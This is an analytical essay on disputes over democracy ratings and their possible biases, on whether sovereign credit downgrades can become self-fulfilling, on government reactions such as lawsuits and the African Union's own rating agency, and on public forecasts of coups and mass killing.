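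Common Dreams' *Democracy Around the World Continues to Weaken* shows that International IDEA's previous report criticized the United States in September 2025, four months before the United States withdrew from the organization. A more careful accusation of retaliation would cite that report, but in February 2025, seven months before it came out, Trump had already ordered the review that led to the withdrawal. The United States also withdrew from 65 other organizations, including the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which do not rate democracies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives the same general reason for all 66, that they "no longer serve American interests."

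This retaliation has not reduced the number of unflattering ratings. V-Dem updates its election indicators only in years with national elections, so the midterm elections of November 2026 could lower the American score further. Freedom House and the Kettering Foundation have launched the *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), a quarterly assessment of the United States alone. Its first issue covers eight areas and puts two of them, government accountability and freedom of the media, in its worst category. Freedom House has thus increased its scrutiny of the United States since losing the grants. It has less to lose by criticising the government now that it no longer relies on federal money, though its critics may call the added scrutiny revenge.

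### When criticism rallies citizens behind their government

A government's rebuttal can win support at home even if it doesn't change the score. Kelley and Simmons' theory of social pressure relies partly on citizens seeing a bad rating and demanding improvement. If citizens instead take offence on their country's behalf, the rating strengthens the government.

Researchers have found both backlash and agreement among residents when outsiders criticise their country. In *How Naming and Shaming Affects Human Rights Perceptions in the Shamed Country*, Ausderan (2014) used opinion surveys from many countries and found that people thought worse of human rights at home when international organisations had publicised abuses there. But outside critics tend to pick countries with serious abuses, which residents may notice without help from abroad.

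Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees the criticism. Tingley and Tomz (2022) showed Americans different accounts of how the United States was meeting its commitments under the Paris climate agreement. People who read that foreign countries had criticised the United States became more supportive of compliance. The effect was strongest when the country had partly met its commitments, and weaker when the government answered the same criticism with a justification.

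This result helps explain why governments publicly rebut ratings. India's information ministry had little chance of persuading Freedom House, but the rebuttal may have given many Indians a reason to discount the rating. The experiment was about climate policy, though, and people may be more sensitive to being told that their country isn't a democracy.

The critic's identity also matters. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2019) found that China's authorities sometimes publicise foreign criticism over human rights when it looks like an attack by a rival power, and that such criticism can make people more satisfied with conditions in China. An authoritarian government has an advantage over the White House here, because it has much more control over which foreign criticism its citizens hear about.

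Governments seem more receptive to criticism from their strategic partners. *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (Terman and Voeten, 2018) examined a UN procedure in which states review one another's human rights records. States were gentler with their strategic partners, but when they did criticise them, the partners accepted their recommendations more often than nearly identical ones from countries with weaker ties. Accepting a recommendation is easy and commits a government to very little, so this is better evidence of how governments respond diplomatically than of whether they reform.

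Democracy ratings come from institutes, but a government can portray them as the work of a foreign state. Freedom House's reliance on US grants made this easy, even though none of that money funded its rating. When the US aid freeze began, China's state broadcaster ran a segment that described American aid as a pretext for interference. Losing the grants could make Freedom House look less tied to the US government, but it won't necessarily look neutral, since Wales called V-Dem biased even though it belongs to a Swedish university.

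Most of this research has people read a single criticism, usually from a foreign government, and measures their reaction right afterward. A yearly rating works more slowly, and many citizens never hear of it. In a divided country, its effect probably also depends on what people already think of the government. For example, a Trump supporter and a Trump opponent could both read V-Dem's report and Wales's reply, and each become more certain of their existing views.

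## Whether democracy ratings are biased, as governments say

Governments that dislike a democracy rating usually call it biased, but they may mean any of three things. A score can contain random error, which raises scores as often as it lowers them. It can systematically favour some countries, such as allies of the United States. Or the producer may define democracy in a way the government rejects, in which case the government would object even to a perfectly accurate score. A producer can reduce random error by asking more experts, but this won't correct a bias the experts share or resolve a disagreement about definitions.

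### India's case against the ratings

*Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (Sanyal and Arora, 2022) makes the case for bias in much more detail than a press statement can. It examines the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) democracy index as well as Freedom House and V-Dem. The Indian prime minister's economic council published the paper, but neither the council nor the government endorses its contents.

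Governments object that a few anonymous experts decide a country's score. V-Dem generally has five experts answer each question about a country and keeps their names confidential. The EIU doesn't disclose how many experts it uses or where they come from. It takes about 15 of its 60 answers from opinion polls where it can, but India's latest suitable poll dated from 2012, so experts answered those questions too.

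The questions also call for judgement, so two honest experts could mean quite different things by the same answer to "How pervasive is corruption?" The choice of questions affects scores too. If a producer asked whether the head of state was democratically elected, Sweden, Norway and Britain would lose points for having monarchs.

Sanyal and Arora then show that India's V-Dem scores fell only where experts supplied the answers:

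| Part of V-Dem's electoral democracy index | Source | 2013 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of population with the vote | Facts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Elected officials | Facts | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Clean elections | Mostly experts | 0.785 | 0.552 |
| Freedom of association | Mostly experts | 0.863 | 0.720 |
| Freedom of expression | Mostly experts | 0.882 | 0.598 |
| Whole index | Both | 0.695 | 0.444 |

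They say these ratings matter because they feed into the World Bank's governance indicators, which make up about 18 to 20 percent of a sovereign credit rating. Each democracy rating is one of many inputs to those indicators, so its share of the credit rating must be much smaller.

Critics elsewhere also point to Freedom House's funding. Royce calculates in *Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude*, an article from a Moscow university, that the US government provided 38 percent of the organisation's funding in 1991–92 and 92 percent in 2020–21. Of 39 senior Freedom House leaders in 2000, 62 percent had been, were or would become officials of the US government or a major American party. Freedom House used no government money for the global rating itself, but its leaders still depended on the US government for most of their budget.

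The table is weaker evidence against the ratings than it looks, because a government can let every adult vote while it jails editors. Steady figures for suffrage therefore don't show that the experts were wrong about the press. Sanyal and Arora also call it arbitrary that Freedom House gave India the same label, Partly Free, as during the Emergency of 1975–76, when the government suspended elections and jailed opponents. But Partly Free covers a wide range of scores. In 2022 India had 33 of 40 points for political rights and 33 of 60 for civil liberties. Two more points for civil liberties would have made it Free, while a country with 10 points for political rights and 30 for civil liberties would also have been Partly Free.

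Their complaint about Freedom House's explanations is stronger. Its report on India mentioned village councils that discriminate against women and minorities, but didn't explain how this had got worse. It noted that Muslims held only 5 percent of seats in the lower house, though their number had risen from 22 to 27. It also cited the killing of five journalists in 2021, the most in any country. The data didn't cover China, and India had 11 percent of the killings in the rest of the world but has 22 percent of the population. These examples don't explain why India's score fell. Still, it fell on particular questions, such as freedom of assembly, which went from 4 points to 2, and weak examples elsewhere in the report don't show that those judgements were mistaken.

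### How experts' answers become scores

Freedom House scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions. An analyst proposes the scores after reading news, academic work and reports from campaign groups, talking to contacts and sometimes doing research on the ground. Staff, advisers and regional experts then discuss the proposed scores at review meetings and try to agree. The 2022 edition involved 128 analysts and 50 advisers. Most analysts work outside the United States, according to *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia, 2024), a reply to critics by one of Freedom House's research directors.

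A review meeting can correct an unusually harsh analyst. But it produces a single agreed number, so readers can't see how much the participants disagreed or whether one confident person swayed the rest.

About two-thirds of V-Dem's experts are citizens or residents of the country they rate. V-Dem records each expert's answers separately, then uses a statistical model to combine them. The model estimates how strict each expert is and gives less weight to experts whose answers often go in the opposite direction from everyone else's.

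To see how the adjustment for strictness works, suppose that press freedom runs from 0 to 10, but experts must grade it from 0 to 4. A lenient expert goes up a grade at 1, 3, 5 and 7. A strict expert goes up at 3, 5, 7 and 9. If a country's true level is 6, the lenient expert gives it a 3 and the strict one gives it a 2. A plain average would depend on which kind of expert V-Dem happened to recruit. But if both have also rated other countries or years, and the strict expert usually comes out about a grade lower, the model can estimate the levels at which each expert goes up a grade. It then treats the 3 and the 2 as the same judgement, that the country is somewhere between 5 and 7.

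Now suppose that ten years later the country is still at 6, but both experts have become stricter and moved all their lines up by 2:

| | True level | Lenient expert | Strict expert | Model's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 to 7 |
| Ten years later | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 to 5 |

V-Dem's model assumes that experts' standards haven't changed, so if they all become stricter at the same time, scores can fall even where democracy hasn't declined. This assumption is central to Little and Meng's criticism of V-Dem in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who include V-Dem's director, accept in their reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, that the model probably couldn't correct for such a shift.

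Random error is easier to handle than bias because averaging reduces it. Little and Meng report that V-Dem's experts typically differ from the average answer by almost one grade on these scales. If their errors are independent, averaging five experts' answers cuts the error to about 0.4 of a grade. V-Dem also publishes a margin of uncertainty with each score. But ranks remain very noisy. Between 2017 and 2022, V-Dem's annual reports ranked India 76th, 128th, 102nd, 145th, 126th and 102nd for the quality of public deliberation, and it's hard to believe that Indian debate changed that much from year to year.

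But random error can't easily explain many changes in the same direction. From 2018 to 2022, Freedom House lowered India's scores on ten questions and raised them on none. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all ten being falls would have been about one in a thousand. The changes aren't fully independent, because the same people score all the questions, but random error is still a poor explanation.

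### Whether Freedom House favours American allies

Nobody knows a country's true level of democracy, so researchers looking for political bias must compare one rating with another. Steiner's *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* puts several democracy indices on comparable scales and checks whether the gaps between Freedom House and the others match countries' relations with the United States, measured by votes at the United Nations, alliances, American aid and diplomatic contacts. Indices can differ for many innocent reasons, but those differences shouldn't correlate with American foreign policy.

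In the published version of his study, Steiner found strong and consistent evidence that Freedom House favoured countries close to the United States before 1988. His results for the period after 1989 were less consistent and gave only tentative evidence of bias. His data for this later period mostly end in 2000, and he warns against applying the findings to recent scores. His method also can't detect a bias that all the indices share.

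Bush (2017), in *The Politics of Rating Freedom*, found a similar pattern in data up to 2004. Countries that voted with the United States at the UN tended to get higher ratings from Freedom House than from Polity, an American academic dataset on political institutions.

Royce extends the comparison to 2018 and claims a much larger effect. He measured closeness to the United States by UN votes and arms purchases, and used two parts of Polity as the standard for democracy. His formula, fitted to 2,864 yearly observations with every variable on a scale from 0 to 100, is

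Freedom House score = 0.646 × Polity score + 0.399 × closeness to the US − 4.8

So if two countries had the same Polity score but one scored 80 for closeness and the other 20, Freedom House would on average rate the first about 24 points higher. Royce also finds that the influence of closeness, relative to that of democracy, roughly doubled between the Cold War and 2014–18.

These figures probably overstate the bias. Freedom House scores things that Polity hardly covers, such as religious freedom and the independence of judges. The countries closest to the United States include most of the rich liberal democracies, which tend to do well on those things, and the formula counts any resulting advantage as bias. Steiner faced a related problem, but he had several benchmarks. Royce relies on one and rejects V-Dem as "manifestly inaccurate", partly because it gives Qatar, an absolute monarchy,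 8 out of 100 for liberal democracy and Russia 6. That is a tiny gap at the bottom of the scale, and listing surprising scores doesn't test whether V-Dem is accurate overall.

Freedom House therefore very likely favoured American allies during the Cold War, and may have continued to do so to a lesser degree. None of these tests covers V-Dem or the scores Freedom House has published since it changed its scale in 2019.

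A tilt towards US allies would also have helped India, which signed new defence agreements with the United States in 2018 and 2020. Freedom House was lowering India's score around the same time.

### Local and foreign experts

Governments also complain that foreigners do the judging. In *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, Bush and Platas (2024) tested whether this matters by giving Freedom House's 25 questions to Ugandan and foreign specialists on Ugandan politics. The Ugandans rated their country about 11 points higher on the 100-point scale. For civil liberties, the Ugandans gave it 34 points and the foreigners gave it 26, barely above the Millennium Challenge Corporation's pass mark of 25.

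The survey left out Freedom House's review meetings, which might have narrowed the gap. Bush and Platas therefore also examined ratings from nearly 2,300 V-Dem experts. On 71 questions that required judgement, experts rating their own country gave significantly higher marks than other experts on 43, lower marks on 14, and similar marks on the other 14.

This doesn't show who is right. Local experts may know more, or they may be kinder to their own country. Different sources could explain some of the gap, since V-Dem's foreign experts rely more on international news and less on official documents and personal experience. Experts also differ in how they grade. When Bush and Platas described an imaginary country where a man planned to vote for an opposition party that campaigned openly, foreigners rated its freedom 3.3 out of 4 and Ugandans rated it 2.5.

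In V-Dem's data, foreign experts rated poor countries slightly more generously than local experts did, while local experts were more generous to rich countries. This is not what we would expect if foreign experts were generally prejudiced against poor countries. Relying on Western experts could therefore inflate Western countries' scores more than it lowers those of poor countries. This should affect V-Dem less than a producer that recruits mostly foreigners, though V-Dem's high share of local experts in Europe might itself raise European scores.

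Hiring more local experts wouldn't satisfy everyone. Bush and Platas also asked people who use such ratings in their work whose ratings they trusted. Americans and Europeans trusted Freedom House and the foreign specialists more than the Ugandan specialists, while Ugandans trusted the Ugandan specialists more than Freedom House.

### The dispute over global decline

The most serious recent challenge to the ratings came from Little and Meng, political scientists in the United States. They asked whether democracy's worldwide decline also appears in facts that take little judgement to establish, such as who won an election.

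Little and Meng found little sign of a global decline in democracy. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of votes and seats has, if anything, shrunk. From 2000 to 2018, leaders who had reached their term limits tried to stay on in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, because governments jailed more journalists while fewer were murdered. When Little and Meng combined their measures, the average kept rising slowly after 2000, while V-Dem's and Freedom House's averages fell modestly.

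Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become harsher after years of alarming news about democracy, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that simple facts don't capture. Little and Meng think harsher experts account for at least part of the gap, and say that people who claim a major decline should have to prove it.

A weakness of their main indicator is that governments also lose elections because they are unpopular. Suppose a third of governments lose in normal times. Then inflation makes voters so angry that 45 percent would lose a fair election, but control of television saves a quarter of those. About a third still lose, so the indicator hasn't moved even though elections have become less fair.

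Knutsen and colleagues reply that many elected leaders now weaken democracy through the courts, the media and civil society, which Little and Meng mostly don't measure. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly fell on V-Dem's electoral democracy index and 11 clearly rose. They also argue that general pessimism could move the index only if it affected most experts and changed their answers to many narrow questions with fixed definitions. They report no evidence of this in their tests, one of which checked whether experts had lowered scores they had already given.

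Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, used only easily observed facts to predict what the main indices should show. They found some decline in democracy, but it started later and was milder than some of the indices suggest. Freedom House's scores fitted the facts particularly badly. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for the suspected bias in surveys about American democracy and didn't find it.

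In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) accept that they hadn't tested directly for bias among experts. To test for this, V-Dem researchers Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts for *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. Of these experts, 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked a random half about the world first and then about their own country, and asked the other half in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world affects how experts judge particular countries, those asked about the world first should judge their own country more negatively.

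On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), experts who thought about the world first rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. For comparison, the researchers also asked whether local restaurants had improved. The experts who thought about the world first gave an average of 0.63, against 0.71 for the others, which was a significant difference.

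Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep global gloom out of their specialist judgements, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. The margin of error for the effect on democracy ratings runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the effect could have been as large as the one on restaurants. The experiment also only changed the order of two questions, which is a very mild substitute for ten years of bad news, and both groups had already read that news.

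Their analysis of the experts' actual V-Dem answers is more useful. Experts who were most pessimistic about the world rated changes in their own country lower than the most optimistic experts did, by about 9 percent of a question's range. Some of that gap could exist because what experts see at home makes them worry about the world. Even if pessimism caused the whole gap, the effect would probably be too small to explain the fall in India's score on V-Dem's electoral index, which lost more than a third of its value in eight years. It could still matter for the world average, which has fallen only slightly. V-Dem's evidence of decline is therefore much stronger for countries with large falls than for the world as a whole.

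### Disagreement about what democracy is

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Little and Meng define democracy mainly by free elections whose losers accept the result. They think a full democracy also needs a free press and protection for rights, but find these hard to measure objectively. V-Dem includes freedom of expression and association even in its electoral index, and Freedom House gives 60 of its 100 points to civil liberties.

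Bush argues that American officials, journalists and scholars prefer and trust Freedom House's ratings largely because they share its ideas about what freedom means and how to score it, and not just because they think its analysts are expert or independent. Aid groups that depend on the US government then have a reason to use the same ratings. Her evidence includes interviews and Freedom House's internal archive. Shared ideas can't be the whole explanation, though. Royce found 30 articles in Russian journals from 2020 to 2024 that seriously engaged with Freedom House's ratings, and 21 of them used the scores without criticism.

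India's government mostly defends its record by pointing to elections, and if democracy means competitive elections, it has a reasonable complaint about Freedom House. Freedom House cut India's score by 11 points between 2018 and 2022, nine for civil liberties and only two for political rights. A minister who defines democracy that way could accept all of those deductions and still reject the label Partly Free.

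The same defence doesn't work against V-Dem, whose experts also thought that India's elections had become much less clean. Sanyal and Arora complain that V-Dem gives India zero for its use of referendums, which they consider impractical in such a large country. That's a fair objection to one measure of participation, but referendums aren't part of the electoral index. To rebut the experts' judgment, India would have to show that its election authorities haven't become less independent and that intimidation of opposition candidates hasn't increased.

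## Credit ratings and instability forecasts that can worsen the risk they report

Governments that attack democracy ratings mostly argue that the scores are wrong. Governments also complain that credit ratings can be self-fulfilling, meaning that a published rating can raise the risk it reports by changing how others act. If a rating agency announces that a government has become more likely to default, investors may charge that government more to borrow, which makes default more likely. Coup forecasts could work in a similar way if officers who read that a coup is likely become more willing to join one.

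### How a downgrade can feed on itself

When a bond matures, governments usually borrow again to repay it, at whatever rate investors then demand. Suppose a country owes $100 billion at 4 percent interest, with $20 billion maturing each year. Its taxes cover all its spending except interest, so it borrows to pay the interest too. At the start of year 1, a rating agency downgrades it, and investors demand 6 percent on all new debt, which it issues as ten-year bonds.

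| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest without a downgrade ($ billion) | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Interest after the downgrade ($ billion) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.6 |

The downgrade costs the government nothing at first, but by year 6 the interest bill, and therefore the deficit, is more than 50% larger than it would have been. The larger deficit gives rating agencies a reason to downgrade the country again.

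Whether this ends in default depends on how strongly each step feeds the next. Suppose that a one-notch downgrade (a notch is one step on the rating scale) raises the interest rate by 0.5 points, and that each extra point of interest later costs the country another 0.4 of a notch on average. The first notch then leads to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of a notch, which leads to 0.04, and so on. The total is

1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 notches

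If more nervous investors add 2 percentage points of interest per notch, the product is 0.8 and the rating falls 5 notches in total. If the product reaches 1, only outside help can stop the downgrades.

A downgrade also raises borrowing costs for companies, because they can rarely get a better rating than their government. This slows the economy and reduces tax revenue. Many banks and pension funds must limit their holdings of bonds rated below investment grade, so a downgrade below that level can force them to sell the government's bonds.

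### Whether ratings move borrowing costs on their own

Governments with worse ratings pay more interest. It is hard to tell how much of the difference the ratings cause, because agencies downgrade countries that are in trouble, and investors can see the trouble for themselves.

One way around this is to look at the exact days when agencies announce their decisions, as *Loanly Governments* (Diebold and Hack, 2026) does for advanced economies. If investors had already taken everything into account, bond yields (the interest rates investors demand) shouldn't move after an announcement. Yields showed no trend beforehand, then shifted within two days, more after downgrades than after upgrades. When yields rose, they stayed higher for more than three years.

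Diebold and Hack think it implausible that rating agencies know things that banks and hedge funds don't. They suggest that an announcement moves yields because it coordinates investors' expectations, or because some funds' rules oblige them to respond to ratings. Either effect could help make a rating self-fulfilling. However, some of their estimates use only downgrades that were followed by a rise in yields, so these estimates show what happens when the market reacts, not how often it reacts.

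*Sovereign Ratings and Risk Pricing, Agency Divergences in the European Union* (Afonso, Alves and colleagues, 2026) splits each rating into the part that economic data would predict and the part that reflects the agency's own judgement. In the euro area, one extra notch of favourable judgement was associated with borrowing costs about 0.5 percentage points lower relative to Germany's. The link was stronger in countries with debts above 100 percent of GDP. This is weaker evidence that ratings cause the difference in borrowing costs, because an agency's judgement may reflect a political crisis that investors can also see but the data don't capture.

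The step down to junk seems to matter most. In a study of 20 countries, Hanusch, Hassan and colleagues (2016) found that the first agency to cut a government to junk raised the yield on its short-term debt by an average of 1.38 percentage points. A second agency's cut added 0.56 points, which was not statistically significant. Only eleven of the countries had been cut to junk, and because the data were annual, the estimate may include the effect of other bad news from the same year.

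A downgrade doesn't always raise borrowing costs. When S&P took away the United States' top rating in August 2011, yields on American government bonds fell on the next trading day because frightened investors bought those same bonds. When S&P cut France's rating in October 2025, the yield on ten-year bonds rose by only three basis points (0.03 percentage points), according to Oninvest's *French bond yields rose after an unscheduled downgrade by S&P*. Together, the studies are good evidence that ratings have some effect of their own, but the effect can be tiny for rich countries with plenty of willing lenders.

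### Whether downgrades push countries into default

The idea that rating agencies can drive a country into crisis goes back to a 1999 paper by Giovanni Ferri, Li-Gang Liu and Joseph Stiglitz on the Asian financial crisis. They argued that the agencies had failed to see the crisis coming and then, to repair their reputations, cut ratings too far. Critics later replied that many downgrades came when the crisis was nearly over, and some after it had ended, which suggests the agencies were following the market.

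The euro crisis revived the argument. Gärtner and Griesbach (2017), in *Rating Agencies, Self-Fulfilling Prophecy and Multiple Equilibria?*, used data from 1999 to 2011 to estimate how interest rates and ratings affected each other. They found that interest rates rose so steeply at low ratings that a country could pass a point of no return, after which rising rates and falling ratings kept making each other worse. By their estimates, only countries well within the A grades were reasonably safe from this.

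El-Shagi and von Schweinitz (2016), in *The joint dynamics of sovereign ratings and government bond yields*, looked for the same threshold in monthly data on 46 countries going back to 1980. They found no second, bad resting point. After a shock, ratings and yields slowly moved back towards high ratings and low interest rates. In their simulations of past episodes, the usual interaction between ratings and yields couldn't produce the worst surges in interest rates, so they attribute these to real changes in the countries' finances or to investors correcting their view of those finances. They also note that a higher rate applies only to new and refinanced debt, so it has to last for years to do much damage, as in the invented country above.

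The longer and wider dataset is the better guide to ordinary downgrades, and it suggests that most of them don't start a spiral. But El-Shagi and von Schweinitz exclude the very worst ratings from their conclusion, and they had few observations of them. Their model also leaves out other economic variables. A spiral is most plausible for a government that is already close to default and has to refinance much of its debt soon. Even then, somebody may stop it. Yields in the euro area's weaker members fell quickly after the summer of 2012 while their ratings stayed low, possibly because the European Central Bank intervened.

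A downgrade can harm a country's economy even if the country doesn't default. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz found that a cut to a B rating or below raises interest rates sharply and for a long time. Kladakis and Skouralis (2025), in *Sovereign credit rating downgrades and Growth-at-Risk*, found that economic growth a year after a downgrade was 1.1 percentage points lower on average, and the threshold for the worst 5 percent of outcomes was almost 3 points lower. To separate the effect of the downgrade from that of the problems that led to it, they used how often large banks had mentioned sovereign ratings in earlier annual reports. Banks probably mention ratings more when they expect trouble, so this method is unlikely to separate the two completely.

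### Lawsuits against S&P in the United States and Italy

Governments have political as well as financial reasons to resent a downgrade. Hanusch and colleagues cite earlier research which found that voters punished governments for downgrades.

Hours before S&P downgraded the United States on 5 August 2011, the US Treasury found that S&P's analysts had overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion. S&P corrected the figure but went ahead with the downgrade. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion, accusing it of defrauding investors with inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. S&P called the suit retaliation for the downgrade. Harold McGraw, the chairman of its parent company, said in a court filing that Timothy Geithner, then treasury secretary, had phoned him three days after the downgrade and warned of a response from the government.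 Geithner denied this.

S&P settled in February 2015, paying $1.375 billion to the Justice Department and a group of states, and withdrew its charge of retaliation. The withdrawal is weak evidence, since a company may drop such a charge in order to settle. Stronger evidence against retaliation is that the investigation began in 2009, two years before the downgrade, and that Moody's, which kept the United States at its top grade in 2011, paid about $864 million over similar claims in 2017. The government had a good case regardless of what Geithner said on the phone. It could still have sued S&P first out of anger, but nobody has shown whether it did.

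After S&P cut Italy's rating by two notches to BBB+ in January 2012, a prosecutor in the southern port of Trani charged S&P, several of its current and former staff and a manager at Fitch with market manipulation. He asked for prison sentences of two to three years, but the court acquitted all the defendants in March 2017. Italy's audit court had separately considered a claim for €234 billion, partly on the ground that S&P had ignored the value of the country's history, art and landscape.

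Neither case changed a sovereign rating. But the analysts in the Trani trial spent years facing possible prison terms over an opinion about public debt before they were acquitted. An agency might reasonably hesitate before the next Italian downgrade, though outsiders would find that hesitation hard to detect.

### European rules on timing

The European Union regulates when agencies announce sovereign ratings. Since 2013 an agency has had to publish a calendar each December with the dates of its sovereign ratings for the coming year. For a government that hasn't asked for a rating, the calendar can list no more than three dates. The dates must be Fridays, and the agency must publish after markets close and at least an hour before they reopen, which gives investors a weekend to read the reasons. Michel Barnier, the commissioner behind the rules, had also wanted a power to suspend the ratings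 of countries in bailout talks, but the Commission dropped this before making its proposal.

Agencies now follow this timetable. MNI's *RATINGS* (2026), a notice for bond traders, listed Moody's decision on France and S&P's decision on the United Kingdom among those due after hours one Friday in April. An agency may depart from its calendar if this is necessary to keep a rating up to date and it explains why, as S&P did when it downgraded France in October 2025.

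A publication calendar can prevent a panic in the middle of a trading day, but a bond fund required to sell after a cut to junk will still have to sell when markets reopen. Rules that make banks and funds rely less on ratings address the cause of these forced sales more directly. Kladakis and Skouralis found that downgrades did less harm to growth where governments had adopted the regulatory reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, some of which were meant to reduce this reliance.

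### Washington's reaction to Moody's in 2025

On 16 May 2025 Moody's became the last of the three big agencies to strip the United States of its top rating, citing rising debt and interest costs. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, responded by attacking the economist Mark Zandi as a longstanding opponent of President Trump, though Zandi worked for Moody's Analytics, a separate business from the one that issues the ratings. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called Moody's ratings a lagging indicator, meaning they reflect what everybody already knows. The yield on 30-year government bonds rose briefly above 5 percent on the next trading day. The administration doesn't appear to have taken any legal action.

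Bessent's objection that ratings only repeat old news is close to the opposite of European politicians' complaint during the euro crisis that ratings could push a country into default. A government that makes both complaints about the same downgrade needs to explain why investors would follow an agency that tells them nothing new. One possible reason is that the rules for banks and funds require it, but politicians seldom say so.

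### Are African countries' ratings too low?

African leaders say that credit rating agencies treat their continent unfairly and that this raises borrowing costs. In February 2025 President William Ruto of Kenya said the agencies had "deliberately failed Africa", according to USAfrica's *Tinubu backs African credit rating agency, calls for fairer assessments* (2025). The month before, the African Union had called Moody's assessment of Kenya inconsistent and flawed. The agencies reject the charge of systemic bias, according to allAfrica's *African Union Launches First Regional Credit Rating Agency* (2026).

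The figure African officials quote most often is a cost of $75 billion, from research by the United Nations Development Programme. USAfrica describes it as the total value of lost opportunities. In the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026), a senior official describes it as excess interest paid every year, and blames risk premiums in general. The yearly figure is hard to believe, because it would be 46 percent of the $163 billion that, according to the African Union, African countries paid in 2024 to service their external debt, including repayments of principal.

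The original estimate has a weakness too. It was based on the difference between the agencies' ratings and scores from a model that relied less on judgement, and it attributed that difference to subjectivity. But a model leaves out things such as how far investors can trust a government's accounts, and an agency that considers them isn't necessarily biased.

*The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Andreas Fuchs and Kai Gehring, 2017) tested for bias more directly by comparing nine agencies based in six countries. Agencies gave better ratings to their home country, to countries that shared its language, and to countries where its banks had lent heavily. Because several agencies rated the same government at the same time, its economic condition can't explain the difference. The big three agencies all have their main offices in the United States or Britain, so many African countries would miss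 out on this favouritism. However, *Are Credit Rating Agencies Regionally Biased?* (A. Talha Yalta and A. Yasemin Yalta, 2018) found favouritism towards the United States but no bias against particular regions.

Investors also seem to charge African governments higher interest than their ratings and economic data would suggest. William Gbohoui and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund found in 2023 that opaque budgets, large informal economies and underdeveloped financial systems could account for much of this premium. If so, better ratings alone would leave part of it in place.

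The most direct test would be to compare default rates. If the agencies were too harsh on Africa, African governments should default less often than equally rated governments elsewhere. Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia all defaulted between 2020 and 2023, which doesn't help the African Union's case, but three defaults during a pandemic and its aftermath can't settle the question. The evidence supports a modest advantage for the agencies' home countries and their friends, but it doesn't establish a bias against Africa as such and falls far short of supporting a cost of $75 billion a year.

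### The African rating agency

The African Union has responded by setting up its own rating agency. In 2017 it told the African Peer Review Mechanism, through which members assess one another's governance, to help member states deal with credit ratings, as the researcher Daniel Cash recounts in *Africa's New Credit Agency* (allAfrica, 2026). The Africa Credit Rating Agency missed launch dates in June and September 2025 and opened in Mauritius on 7 October 2026. It doesn't seem to have published any government ratings yet.

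The Africa Credit Rating Agency resembles a counter-index, but its founders have tried to limit government influence over it. According to Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026), it is privately run and self-funded, and governments can't own shares in it. The African Union presents it as an addition to the big three rating agencies, not a replacement.

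The Institute for Security Studies' *Can an African Credit Rating Agency overcome investor scepticism?* says sceptics ask whether Africa would be "marking its own homework". Chatham House's *Why an African Credit Rating Agency isn't a good idea* (2025) argues that an Africa-only agency will serve the continent badly as long as its borrowers compete in a global market. A high rating lowers a government's borrowing costs only if lenders believe it, and lenders know that the African Union wanted this agency because it thought existing ratings were too low. At the launch, African Union Commission chair Mahmoud Ali Youssouf said that the agency would have to stay independent to earn investors' confidence, and that it wouldn't significantly reduce borrowing costs by itself.

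The Chinese rating agency Dagong gained attention abroad by rating the United States below China. In 2018 Chinese regulators suspended it from taking new business for a year because it had sold consulting services to companies it rated. The World Bank had much the same conflict of interest with its Doing Business ranking.

The African agency may be more useful where the big three don't compete. They rate only 32 African states and leave 23 unrated. The African agency also plans to start with debt in local currencies, according to Megatrends Afrika's *Judging One's Own Credit*. A lender who knows nothing about a government's finances could learn something from a careful local report, even if the agency slightly favours the government.

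### Public forecasts of coups, state failure and mass killing

Several organisations publish lists of countries at risk of violence or collapse. The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, ranks more than 160 countries each year by the chance that a new mass killing will begin. It defines a mass killing as an armed group deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within a year. It gives each country a probability, so readers can check the list as a whole against later events.

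The Fragile States Index, from the Fund for Peace in Washington, scores countries from 0 to 10 on each of 12 indicators, such as economic decline and divisions among elites, and adds up the scores. It gives no probability of any event, so it can't be right or wrong in the way a forecast can, though readers often take it for one. CoupCast, which the American foundation One Earth Future started but no longer runs, estimated the monthly chance of a coup attempt in each country.

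Coups depend on expectations even more than debt does. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues from interviews with participants in Ghana's coups that most soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. This is why plotters rush to announce on the radio that they have already succeeded. A forecast that convinced officers that their colleagues were about to join a coup could similarly lead them to join. A president frightened by the forecast might also purge the army, which could provoke officers into a coup.

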